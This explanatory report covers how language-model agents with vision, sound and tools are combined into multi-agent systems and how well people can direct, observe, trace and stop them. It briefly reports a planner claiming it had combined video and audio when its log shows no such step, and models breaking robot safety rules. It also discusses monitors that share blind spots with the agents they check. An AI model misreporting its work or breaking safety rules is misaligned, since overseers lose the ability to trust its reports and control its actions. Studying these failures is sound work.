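# How language-model agents with vision, sound and tools combine into multi-agent systems, and what this does to human control

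## Agents, tools, multi-agent systems and what control means

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. On its own it cannot open a file, send an e-mail or move a robot arm. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, act through tools and observe the results. A tool is any program, model or service that accepts a structured request and returns a result. Two or more agents that affect one another, through messages, shared files or a shared environment, form a multi-agent system.

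Businesses already use agents routinely, but mostly not yet in teams. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe what insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups told them in mid-2026. Many organisations run several agents, but few connect them on purpose, except in coding. Commercial coding products already start worker agents under an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among them and combines their results. Elsewhere, agents tend to interact by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

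### The agent loop

Reid and colleagues break the loop into three repeating steps: the agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, and observes the outcome. They do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. They use "plan" to mean that the agent produces output that people would call planning if a human had written it, which does not show whether the agent has understanding or intent.

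*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Software on the user's computer assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

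Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same cycle as three equations (slightly simplified here):

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The history $h_t$ begins with the task and holds everything up to step $t$. The language model supplies the function $\pi$, which picks an action $a_t$ from that history. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ adds the action and the observation to the history for the next step.

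An agent has four parts: the model, the tools, the memory, and the harness, which is the software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in a loop. An organisation can add a checkpoint to the harness that holds an action until a person approves it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, adds a verifier at the same point, which is a program or a second model that examines a proposed action before the harness carries it out.

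An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. Short-term memory is the history itself, and its size is limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of these items preserves the model's understanding of the conversation so far, but it is encrypted and the user cannot read it. From then on, the model works from a record that differs from the one a person can inspect. Long-term memory is a store outside the prompt, for example of summaries or documents, from which the agent retrieves what is relevant to the current step.

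### A tool call

A model can only use a tool that someone has described to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting language models with outside programs, lays down a format for such descriptions. Each tool has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The model chooses a tool from the list and fills in the inputs. In this format, a call to a program that recognises objects in pictures could look as follows (an invented example, without the bookkeeping fields):

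```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "detect_objects",
    "arguments": { "image": "meeting-room.jpg" }
  }
}
```

The program replies in the same style:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "3 people, 1 laptop, 1 whiteboard" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness adds the reply to the history, and the model continues from there. If the picture did not exist, the reply would contain an explanation and have "isError" set to "true", and the model could try a different file name.

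This exchange would work the same way if the name "detect_objects" referred to a weather database, a speech recogniser, a robot controller or another agent, as long as that system accepted a request of this shape and sent back a reply. That is why composition, which means building a system from agents, models and tools that also work separately, needs so little special engineering. It also means that an agent can call another agent without any sign of this in the request.

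The protocol leaves the human role largely to whoever builds the application. Its tools are "model-controlled", so the model can find and call them without a separate instruction from the user. The specification recommends, using the word "should", that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications display which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. It reserves "must" for binding requirements, such as that the program behind the tool validate its inputs and control access. An earlier edition, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), likewise lists time limits on calls and a log of tool use as recommendations. A product can therefore comply with the protocol whether it asks its user before every call or never asks.

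### Images and sound

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or video. There are two ways to add one to a text-only agent.

The object detector above is an example of one of them, which Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026) call delegated perception in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*. The agent's own model handles only text, so it calls a specialist model, trained for a single kind of task, which returns text such as captions, transcripts, or the coordinates of boxes around objects.

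The alternative is to train the model to take in images or sound directly. In their survey, Mokaria and colleagues distinguish two designs. In late fusion, a separate encoder turns the picture into numbers, and another trained layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. In early fusion, a single network processes pieces of text, image and sound together. The survey's examples of early fusion include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024.

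When a text-only model delegates perception to a tool that reports in words, information is lost. The description "3 people, 1 laptop, 1 whiteboard" leaves out what is written on the whiteboard, and the model gets that text only if it calls another tool. Mokaria and colleagues conclude, from work on robotics, web navigation, video and media editing, that systems which fuse the modalities generally outperform systems which pass everything through language. They treat audio transcripts as a case with little loss, but they also list tone of voice among the things that translation into text removes, so relying on transcripts seems safe only when the speaker's delivery doesn't matter.

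In return, delegation produces text that people can read. For images, Xu points out that when separate tools recognise the characters, layout and objects on a page, a person can check their reports before the agent acts on them. Developers face the same choice with speech. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes both a single model that handles audio input, reasoning and spoken output in one session, and a chain that converts speech to text, passes it to a text agent, and converts the reply to speech. OpenAI suggests the chain to developers who want to store the transcript, run policy checks before the agent responds, or hold back the spoken reply until the system has reached an approved answer. The text can still be wrong. If a detector miscounts the people in a room, a reviewer who sees only its report will miss the error.

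Many systems mix the two approaches. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can return an image or a sound recording instead of a description, which helps only if the model receiving it can process images or sound.

### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues treat a system as one agent if it has a single reasoning locus, meaning that perception, planning and action all take place in one sequential loop under one running instance of a language model. It remains one agent if it uses tools or has the model criticise its own draft. Codex, for example, is one agent even though it may call its model dozens of times to produce one diagram, because every call continues the same history. A system has several agents when several model-driven loops communicate.

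Reid and colleagues clarify that two running copies of the same design are two agents, since each has its own context. They also count anything through which one agent affects another as a link between them, such as a file that one writes and the other reads.

By these criteria the object detector is not an agent, because it answers once and has no loop. If the same request went to a program that planned, called its own tools and then replied, the result would be a multi-agent system, even though the caller's history would contain only one tool call. Some products are hard to classify. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, one model listens and speaks while a separate backend reasons and calls tools, and the user can keep talking while the backend works. A developer could reasonably describe the backend as either a tool of the voice model or a second agent.

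The line between one agent and several is also partly a design choice. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a way to convert a multi-agent system into one agent with a library of skills, each replacing a separate agent. The converted system performs nearly as well as the original while processing far less text and responding faster. However, it chooses skills less accurately once the library passes a certain size, mainly when the skills are similar. Builders who keep several agents must settle who may send messages to whom and who makes decisions.

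### Directing, observing, tracing and stopping

In the cases below, controllability means how well the responsible people can direct, observe, trace and stop a system. With a single agent it is fairly clear what each of these involves.

Directing a system means that instructions reach every part and every part follows them. If an office manager forbids orders from a supplier, for example, every clerk stops ordering there, including one who started that morning. A single agent receives its instructions in the prompt. Codex marks each item in the prompt with a role, and instructions from the system or the developer take priority over those from the user. When an agent can create other agents, someone also has to decide what the new ones may do. Reid and colleagues advise generally giving new agents only a subset of their creator's permissions.

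Observing means that people can see what each part of the system does. In an office, a manager can check a shared task list to see what each clerk is working on. For a single agent, a reviewer reads the trace, which is the recorded sequence of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The reviewer needs access to the trace and must also be able to understand the entries and keep up with them.

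Tracing means following an outcome back to its cause. For example, when a customer receives a wrong invoice, the accounts team traces the error by finding the order form on which someone typed the wrong price. Reid and colleagues regard tracing a single agent as straightforward record-keeping, since one trace contains the whole chain of actions. Gaps in the record, such as an encrypted summary, make it harder.

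Stopping means that people can halt or correct the whole system. For example, when a director calls off a faulty mailing, the print room, the post room and the outside courier all stop work on it. With one agent, the user can close the program or refuse the next tool call. Neither step reverses what the agent has already done, so Xu separates read-only queries from actions such as payments, which need extra verification or a person's confirmation first.

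People can have some of the abilities involved in control without having others. For example, a good log lets people trace an error that nobody observed at the time, and a person with a stop button may have no way to tell when to press it. Reid and colleagues group observing and intervening under oversight, but the cases are easier to compare when the two are kept separate.

This is a working definition, and others exist. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards body ISO, covers topics including the observation of a system's state, its transitions between states, and the process and cost of transferring control. In control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer machines and processes, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it to any desired state. The working definition includes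 observability, which control theory treats as a separate property. It doesn't require that the system can be driven to any desired state, because nobody can list all the states of a group of language models.

All nine cases raise the question of which properties of the parts carry over to the whole. Even if every agent in a system follows its instructions, leaves a complete trace and stops on command, the system as a whole may not. A similar problem arises within a single agent, Codex. Its sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and networks a program can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so a user who knows that the command-line tool is confined does not yet know whether the agent is. Reid and colleagues go further and argue that failures in multi-agent systems "do not decompose across individual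 agents", so the system itself has to be governed. This may not be equally true of directing, observing, tracing and stopping, so it needs to be checked case by case.

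## HuggingGPT: a text-only model directs vision and speech models

In early 2023, the language models behind ChatGPT took only text from developers and returned only text. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected these models to specialist models for images, sound and video, so that a user could name a picture file and get a spoken answer. The specialist models came from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models with written descriptions. The system handled 24 types of task. It remains the clearest early demonstration that a text-only language model can direct models that work with other kinds of data.

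The language model acts as an orchestrator, but HuggingGPT is not quite a multi-agent system because the specialists are tools, like the object detector described earlier. The language model plans, acts and observes, but it makes the whole plan at the start and sees the results only when it writes the reply.

### One request from start to finish

In one published example, HuggingGPT receives the request "read the image example.jpg for me", and the image shows a printed invoice number. It handles the request in four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation.

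For the planning, the software sends the language model the request, the list of task types, a few sample plans and the conversation so far. The language model returns a plan in a fixed format (layout tidied here):

```json
[
  { "task": "image-to-text", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
    "args": { "image": "example.jpg" } },
  { "task": "text-to-speech", "id": 1, "dep": [0],
    "args": { "text": "<resource>-0" } }
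]
```

The "dep" field lists the tasks that have to finish first, and -1 means there are none. The speech task depends on task 0. Its input is a placeholder for task 0's output, since no model has read the invoice yet.

Next, the language model chooses a model for each task. Hugging Face offers far too many models to describe in one prompt, so the software keeps only those of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads, and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt along with the request. The language model answers with the name of one model and a reason. For task 0 it picked trocr-base-printed, a Microsoft model that recognises printed text, and for task 1 it picked fastspeech2-en-ljspeech, a speech model from Facebook. In several other examples, it chose a model that writes captions for the same task type, image-to-text. A caption would have been useless here, so the choice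 had to fit the word "read" in the request as well as the task type.

In the execution stage, the software starts each task once the tasks it depends on have finished, running several at once if possible. The text recogniser returned "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". The software replaced the placeholder with this text, and the speech model turned it into a sound file, da5s.wav.

Finally, the language model receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes the response. In this case it gave the invoice number, linked to the sound file and named both models.

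### Text as the common interface

The language model handled only text and file names in this exchange, not images or audio. Shen and colleagues describe language as a generic interface between models, and the design depends on two properties of language.

In HuggingGPT, the language model needs only a description of a tool to use it, so a developer can add a new specialist model without retraining anything. The language model can also pass on things it cannot perceive, because it refers to them by name. In one example, one specialist extracts a person's pose from a photo, and a second draws a girl reading a book in the same pose. The second specialist receives the pose as an image, but the language model only has to write in the plan that task 1 uses the output of task 0.

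HuggingGPT selects models by their descriptions, so the quality of its selections depends on the quality of those descriptions. The models' developers wrote the ones on Hugging Face for other people, and sometimes to advertise. One entry in HuggingGPT's catalogue includes the claim that "FLAN-T5 is just better at everything". Download counts are a rough substitute for a test of quality, and Shen and colleagues defend them only "to some extent".

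### How well it planned

Shen and colleagues mainly tested the planning, since the later stages depend on it. They collected 3,497 requests, had GPT-4 write a reference plan for each, and checked whether other language models chose the same task types. They did not check each task's arguments, so a plan could count as correct even if it named the wrong file. On requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5 matched the reference in 53% of cases, compared with 24% for Vicuna and 6% for Alpaca, two small open models.

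A smaller test showed that GPT-4's plans are a weak reference standard. Human experts wrote the reference plans for 46 more complex requests. GPT-4 reached an accuracy of only 41% on plans in which one task follows another and 58% on plans with branches. GPT-3.5 reached 18% and 21%, respectively.

Three experts also judged how the system handled 130 requests from beginning to end. When GPT-3.5 directed the other models, 91% of the plans could run and 78% were a sensible way to meet the request, but only 63% of the requests ended in a satisfactory result. A user who saw no error message therefore could not conclude that the system had done what they asked.

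Shen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The language model may produce a plan that can't be carried out, calling it repeatedly takes time, and a prompt can hold only a limited number of model descriptions. The language model also sometimes ignores the required output format, which interrupts the workflow. The figures in this section date from 2023 and don't show how well current models plan.

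### Why builders still use specialists

Leading models no longer need a specialist model to process images. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) examines GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on a range of vision tasks and finds that it now competes with specialists at detecting objects and at segmentation, which means marking the exact area that each object covers. It still lags on tasks that need precise geometry, consistency over time, faithful reconstruction or expert knowledge. Many models also take in speech directly, like the single-model voice agents described earlier. Builders now usually add specialists for cost, speed or precision.

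Using a separate object detector can save a lot of computation. *Rethinking Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) compares three ways to detect objects in a standard set of photos. It scores them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the objects and placing boxes around them accurately. A specialist detector scored 0.485 and needed 198 billion calculations per picture. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, scored 0.307 on its own with 966 billion. A combination of the two scored 0.542 with 270 billion. The vision-language model's result looks worse than GPT-6 Astra's in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, but the tests are different, and general models have been improving quickly. Precision is becoming a weaker reason to keep a separate object detector, at least for everyday photos.

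Speed is a more lasting reason, because it follows from how these models produce their answers. The model in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) locates objects in three dimensions and takes about 2.7 seconds per image. It is slower than specialist vision models partly because it uses a large language model to write the coordinates of each object's bounding box as text, piece by piece.

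A specialist can also be very small if it has only one job. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) tested how well a compact detector trained for the task could outline objects. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed objects and false alarms, was 72.2%. SAM3, a general segmentation model not trained for the task, scored 59.8% and took almost 20 times as long. The paper gives harvest planning as a use where such a difference would matter.

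### A supervisor with fast specialists

*One Supervisor, Many Modalities* (Saini and Bishwas, March 2026) applies this reasoning to a system that handles text, images, audio, video and documents together. A supervisor breaks up a request, sends the parts to suitable tools and combines the results. Saini and Bishwas both work at PwC US, part of a large consulting and accounting firm, and they evaluated their own system.

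When a request arrives, ordinary code first identifies the type of any attached file. A small language model with 3.8 billion parameters then assigns the request to one of eight routes, such as audio, vision, document or "complex". On the vision route, a picture may go to YOLO, an object detector; on the audio route, a recording goes to a speech recogniser. A small language model converts the user's words into input for the specialist model and converts its output back into ordinary language. For requests without attachments, another component predicts whether a cheap language model can handle the question or an expensive one is needed.

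The descriptions that guide these choices are stricter than HuggingGPT's. Besides the input and output types, each specifies what must be true before a call, what the tool guarantees afterwards, and how long the call usually takes, so the supervisor can compare tools by speed as well as purpose.

According to Saini and Bishwas, the YOLO detector processes a video frame in 180 milliseconds, while a language model that processes the frame directly needs 2.4 seconds, about 13 times as long. They don't name the language model or the hardware, so it is hard to tell how a current model would compare. The detector is also only one part of the process, and the image tools as a whole, including the small language model, take between 0.8 and 2.1 seconds.

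Saini and Bishwas tested the system on 2,847 requests against a version that followed a fixed decision tree. The median time to a correct answer fell from 4.2 to 1.18 seconds and the cost per request from 15 to 5 US cents, while accuracy was 99.2%, against 99.8% for the decision-tree version. Specialists account for only part of the gain. Removing them and their small language models raised the time by 45%, and running independent tasks one at a time instead of in parallel raised it by 42%.

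### Training a small model to orchestrate

HuggingGPT used only a prompt to make a general language model act as an orchestrator. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, instead trained a model for the role. The model, called Orchestrator, is based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. It directs web search, a code interpreter, mathematics and coding models, and general models much larger than itself, such as GPT-5. Like HuggingGPT, it chooses among tools by their descriptions, but its tools and test questions involve only text.

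Su and colleagues used training because prompted models delegate badly. In a pilot test on 300 questions, they asked two models to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 gave the work to itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, and Qwen3-8B gave it to GPT-5 in 73%.

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the choices that led to high rewards. Here the training compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. The reward for an attempt $\tau$ is:

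$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \sum_k P_k \, \tilde{M}_k(\tau) & \text{if } \tau \text{ solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The values $M_k$ measure how often the attempt called each tool, whether it succeeded, and how much money and time it used, with money and time counted as negative. The tilde means that each value is rescaled so that the lowest in the batch of attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weights $P_k$, also between 0 and 1, represent how much the user cares about each measure.

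In one example from the paper, a company employee with confidential data wants to avoid outside services. Local search and two open models that the company can run itself have a weight of 1, while web search and two OpenAI models have a weight of 0. A correct attempt then gets a higher reward if it uses the favoured tools more. However, calling web search does not lower the reward, because a weight of 0 adds nothing to the formula. The user's preference steers the orchestrator without forbidding any tool, so an operator who wanted to rule out web search would have to remove it from the list of tools.

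The table compares Orchestrator with GPT-5 on three tests: the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions; FRAMES, whose questions require several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Cost and time are averages over the first two tests.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (US cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
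| GPT-5 with search, code and other basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Orchestrator with basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator leads GPT-5 with basic tools by only two or three points. On τ²-Bench, the lead depends on which GPT-5 figure one uses, because OpenAI reported 84.2% and Su and colleagues could not reproduce it. The saving is more convincing, since Orchestrator costs less than a third as much. It still calls GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, having learned when the more expensive model is worth the cost.

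Su and colleagues also tested how well an orchestrator can choose tools from descriptions alone. They replaced the language models among its tools with others that were absent from its training. A language model wrote a description of each replacement after reading how it handled ten sample tasks. Orchestrator's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%, but the next best orchestrator reached only 17.8% with the same tools. This is better evidence for selection by description than HuggingGPT's examples, and the descriptions were based on observed performance instead of a developer's own account.

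### Controllability

People have an unusually good opportunity to direct HuggingGPT, because the whole plan exists before any specialist model runs and is short enough to read. A person could delete a task, change a file name or reject the plan. Shen and colleagues don't describe an approval step, and their software goes straight from planning to choosing models, but a developer could easily add one.

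This opportunity shrinks in systems that plan as they go. Orchestrator decides on each call after seeing the previous result, for up to 50 turns, so there is never a complete plan to approve. Users can state preferences in advance, and Orchestrator scored higher than GPT-5 on a test of how well each model followed them, 46.7 against 34.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. The score also depends on ability, because an unsolved task counts as zero. Saini and Bishwas's supervisor can ask the user for clarification when its confidence falls below a threshold, which helps only if the system detects that something is wrong. In one of their cases, the text recogniser struggled with handwritten notes, so the supervisor switched to another tool and asked what the user wanted from the notes.

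A specialist model's mistakes are hard to detect when the planner doesn't receive the image. In another of HuggingGPT's published examples, a user asks what the animal in a photo is and what it is doing. The photo shows a tiger. One specialist classified it as a tiger with a score of 89%, while another produced the caption "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock", with no score. The language model correctly answered that it was a tiger, but it could only compare the two reports. If the captioning model had been the only one in the plan, nothing in the text would have revealed the mistake. Someone reading the log would have to open the photo to find it, which is easy with one file but much harder when the images come from a moving robot's camera.

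*Be My Eyes* (2025) describes a partial remedy. A small vision-language model describes the image to a larger text model, which can send follow-up questions before it answers. These questions help when the first description left something out, but less when the small model has misread the image, because the same model answers them.

Errors in HuggingGPT are easier to trace through the log than through the reply. The log links every result to a numbered task and a named model, so the zebra error can be traced to the captioning model, although the log doesn't show why that model went wrong. The reply is less reliable. In the tiger example, the language model gave 77.8% confidence that the animal was lying down, but that number isn't in the results, where "sitting" scored higher than "laying down". In another example, the user asked for a video with a voice-over. The language model wrote that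 it had combined the video and the audio, but the log contains only two separate files and no task that joined them. Saini and Bishwas's supervisor also records the tools it calls, their inputs and the time they take, so an investigator can check its answers against that record.

Stopping HuggingGPT is simple because the specialist models do nothing until the software calls them. Once someone closes the program, no new task starts, and a model already running finishes at most one picture, text or sound file. But if one of the tools were itself an agent, it could keep making calls after the program that started it had closed.

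## A robot team whose agents share one vision-language model

*Multi-Agent Robotic Control with Onboard Vision-Language Models* (Rachwal, Majek and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm. It moves packages on request, checks them for damage, straightens them on the racks, searches for objects and looks out for hazards. Its planner works with other agents, two of which monitor the camera feed continuously, whereas HuggingGPT's specialist models run only when called.

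The demonstration dates from July 2026. The warehouse and robot were simulated, but the agents ran on a real mini PC that a robot could carry. Their language models have 3 to 20 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on the PC without a network connection. A small model can fail to follow a prompt that covers five kinds of work, so each agent has a narrower job.

### The planner and the agents under it

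The orchestrator, called Megamind, alternates between two states. In the planning state, it picks the next task from a queue and hands it to another agent. When that agent returns its output, Megamind switches to the analysis state and judges whether the task succeeded. If the task failed, Megamind adds corrective steps to the queue. The queue tracks progress, so the model doesn't have to keep the whole job in memory.

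The inspection agent watches the front camera for misplaced boxes, obstructions and spills. The safety agent watches the same camera for violations of workplace rules. Another agent drives the base through Nav2, and a separate one moves the arm through MoveIt 2, both established robotics programs. The operator types requests and sees live video and status updates on a screen.

Megamind, the inspection agent and the safety agent share one vision-language model, Liquid AI's LFM2-VL-3B. The project's documentation, *agentic mobile manipulator*, assigns planning, dialogue and instruction parsing to a separate text model, gpt-oss-20b, so Megamind does not seem to use the shared model for everything. The agents are therefore more alike in how they interpret images than in how they plan.

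### One box in the aisle

Suppose the robot is delivering a package for the operator when a loose box appears in the aisle. The inspection agent sends a camera image to the vision-language model, which writes a short description and flags up to three issues. A second call sorts them into things the robot can pick up ("box" or "trash"), obstacles it can only report ("other") and false alarms ("nothing"). Megamind then receives a record that could look like this (the layout and values are invented):

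```json
{
  "type": "box",
  "pose": { "position": [4.2, 1.7, 0.2], "rotation": [0, 0, 90] },
  "description": "Cardboard box lying in the aisle"
}
```

Anomalies enter a high-priority queue, so Megamind interrupts the delivery. It can then order the navigation agent to drive to the box. Nav2 plans the route and moves the base, and the navigation agent reports back. If Megamind judges that the robot has arrived, it can have the other agent grasp the box, and the robot then takes it to an inspection area. If the grasp fails, Megamind adds corrective steps and tries again.

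In this example, a model's finding takes priority over a person's request. A false alarm could interrupt the delivery just as a real box would, and Rachwal and colleagues describe no way for the operator to restore the delivery's priority.

The demonstration also skips the difficult step of locating the box. The inspection agent gets the box's exact position from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate it from its sensors, and a small error could make the arm miss.

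### The three stages of the safety agent

The safety agent first prompts the vision-language model to describe the scene and list up to three possible hazards with clear visual evidence, such as a pallet in front of an exit.

For each hazard, the agent then searches a database of warehouse-related rules from OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety. The database stores each passage as a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a search for "pallet in front of an exit" can find a rule about obstructed escape routes. Another small model reranks the results, and the agent keeps at most three relevant excerpts.

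In the last stage, the vision-language model receives the original image, its own description and the excerpts, and decides whether the hazard breaks a rule. If so, it names the rule, quotes a supporting passage, rates the severity as low, medium or high, and gives a brief reason. The agent logs the violation and reports it to the operator.

An operator can check such a report against the rule it cites, which is much easier than checking a warning that cites no rule. But the last two stages deal only with hazards that the first stage identified. If the model overlooks the pallet, the agent never searches for the relevant rule, even though the last stage has access to the image. The agent also skips a frame if it looks very similar to the previous one. This saves computation, but a thin spill might change too little of the picture to trigger a new check.

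### What the team measured

Rachwal and colleagues report measurements for only one ability, recognising the condition of a box. The original model struggled with this, so they trained it further on labelled images from the simulation, with descriptions written by a much larger model. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% before this training to 91.5% after it. They did not compare the team of agents with a single agent or a rival system. They report success in all five categories of task, but do not give the number of attempts, success rates or response times. AMD, which makes the mini PC's processor, funded the work, and some of the authors work at Liquid AI.

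The rise in accuracy probably hides a loss. The share of negative cases that the model got right rose from 54% to 95.5%. The paper omits the corresponding figure for positive cases, but if the test contained equal numbers of both, it follows from the accuracy:

$$\text{positives correct} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{negatives correct}$$

This gives 99.4% before training and 87.5% after. Assuming equal numbers also reproduces the paper's F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, so the assumption is probably right. The paper doesn't specify whether "positive" means a damaged box or a good one. If it means damaged, the trained model raises far fewer false alarms but misses one damaged box in eight, while the original misses almost none.

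An earlier stage of the project, which Liquid AI announced in *Agentic robotics at the edge* (2025), tested autonomous inspection in hundreds of simulated warehouse scenarios. These tests are good evidence that the models can run on a small computer, but weaker evidence that the robot would work among real shelves and people.

### A larger planner with a learned movement model

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) also put a vision-language model in charge, but tested the system on real robots. This model, the orchestrator, directs a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To pack a suitcase for London, for example, the orchestrator checks the weather forecast and tells the movement model to pack the rain jacket. The movement model breaks this into shorter steps, such as picking up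 the jacket, and the orchestrator decides when each instruction is complete.

The team ran tests on eight long tasks with two types of two-armed robot. The movement model alone reached progress scores of up to 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. The team also replaced its specially trained orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists how often subtasks failed with each orchestrator and why.

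| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5 | 9 |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| Movement model failed | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 22 |

Most of the improvement came from planning. The movement model also failed less often, although both systems used the same one. The better orchestrator may have given it instructions that were easier to carry out. If so, a failure rate measured for the movement model under one orchestrator would not hold under another.

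A planner can also make a movement model perform worse. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, let language models accept, change or replace the movements that a movement model proposed for a simulated arm. On 40 familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the movement model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, otherwise the strongest model in the study, overrode it too often. Several language models helped somewhat on three new tasks that the movement model could not do. A planner seems most useful when a task requires knowledge or planning that the movement model lacks, as the suitcase task does.

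The two designs leave different records of movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a mode in which the movement model writes its next steps, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it acts. Rachwal and colleagues use conventional programs partly because learned movement models are hard to explain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind extended its design to entire humanoid robots and to teams of different robots.

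### What the text leaves out

Megamind's record of the box contains a category, a position and a short description. If the description doesn't mention a leak, that information is lost, as with the writing on the whiteboard. The limit of three issues per image can also cause omissions in a cluttered aisle. The operator can watch the live video, but an investigator would need the images to find such an omission, and Rachwal and colleagues don't describe storing them with the log.

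Berman and colleagues measured how this kind of translation affects performance. They replaced the camera images in their robot tests with descriptions by Gemini 3.1, the best model they found for answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. A good description can therefore help a model that reads images poorly, but it leaves out details that a stronger model could have used.

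A written record can also be detailed and wrong. In one trial with a real four-legged robot, Opus 4.6's reasoning placed a small trash can safely to the left. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres before people stopped the robot.

### A monitor with the same blind spots

The safety agent could in principle catch what the inspection agent misses, but both use the same trained model and front camera. If the model doesn't recognise a clear liquid on a concrete floor, both agents are likely to miss it, and their agreement that the floor is dry would give the operator little extra reason to believe it. The safety agent's last stage has a similar weakness, because the model's input includes its own description when it judges a hazard. These weaknesses follow from the design, but Rachwal and colleagues did not measure how often the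 agents make the same mistake.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides some evidence from medical images that a model can be more likely to accept its own errors. Six models answered questions about the images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors, the odds of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B accepting a wrong answer were 4.36 times as high when the answer was its own. The effect may be smaller or larger for warehouse hazards, but it is a good reason to give the monitor a different model.

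Using a different model to check the robot's work doesn't help if the camera image doesn't show the problem. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a vision-language model judged from a fixed camera whether a robot had completed a task with a tray. Further training of the robot reduced the number of failures that the judge wrongly accepted. But the judge accepted a larger share of the failures the robot still made, because most of them happened below the tray's rim, where the camera gave weaker evidence. A monitor's measured error rate can therefore become outdated when the robot improves, even if nobody changes the monitor. A second camera or a distance sensor would help more here than another model judging the same image.

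### Stopping a moving robot

As Rachwal and colleagues describe it, the safety agent reports violations but cannot stop the robot. The agent makes at least two calls to the vision-language model before it reports, and a person then has to read the report and act. Closing Megamind may not stop the robot either, since Nav2 or MoveIt could still be carrying out its last command, so a stop command has to reach the programs that control the motors.

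Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, measured how quickly language models respond when directing a humanoid robot. They mostly used scripted text commands with artificial sensor readings, and repeated the tests in a physics simulation. The models' median response times ranged from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 1.3 to 5.9 metres in that time. The test allowed half a second for a stop after the camera disconnected.

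Running a small model on local hardware shortened the delay but did not make the system safer. The fastest model, Qwen3-8B, ran on a local graphics card and broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the longest median delay and broke none under the same conditions. These models are older or smaller than the current leaders, so the number of violations is weak evidence of what the best models would do now.

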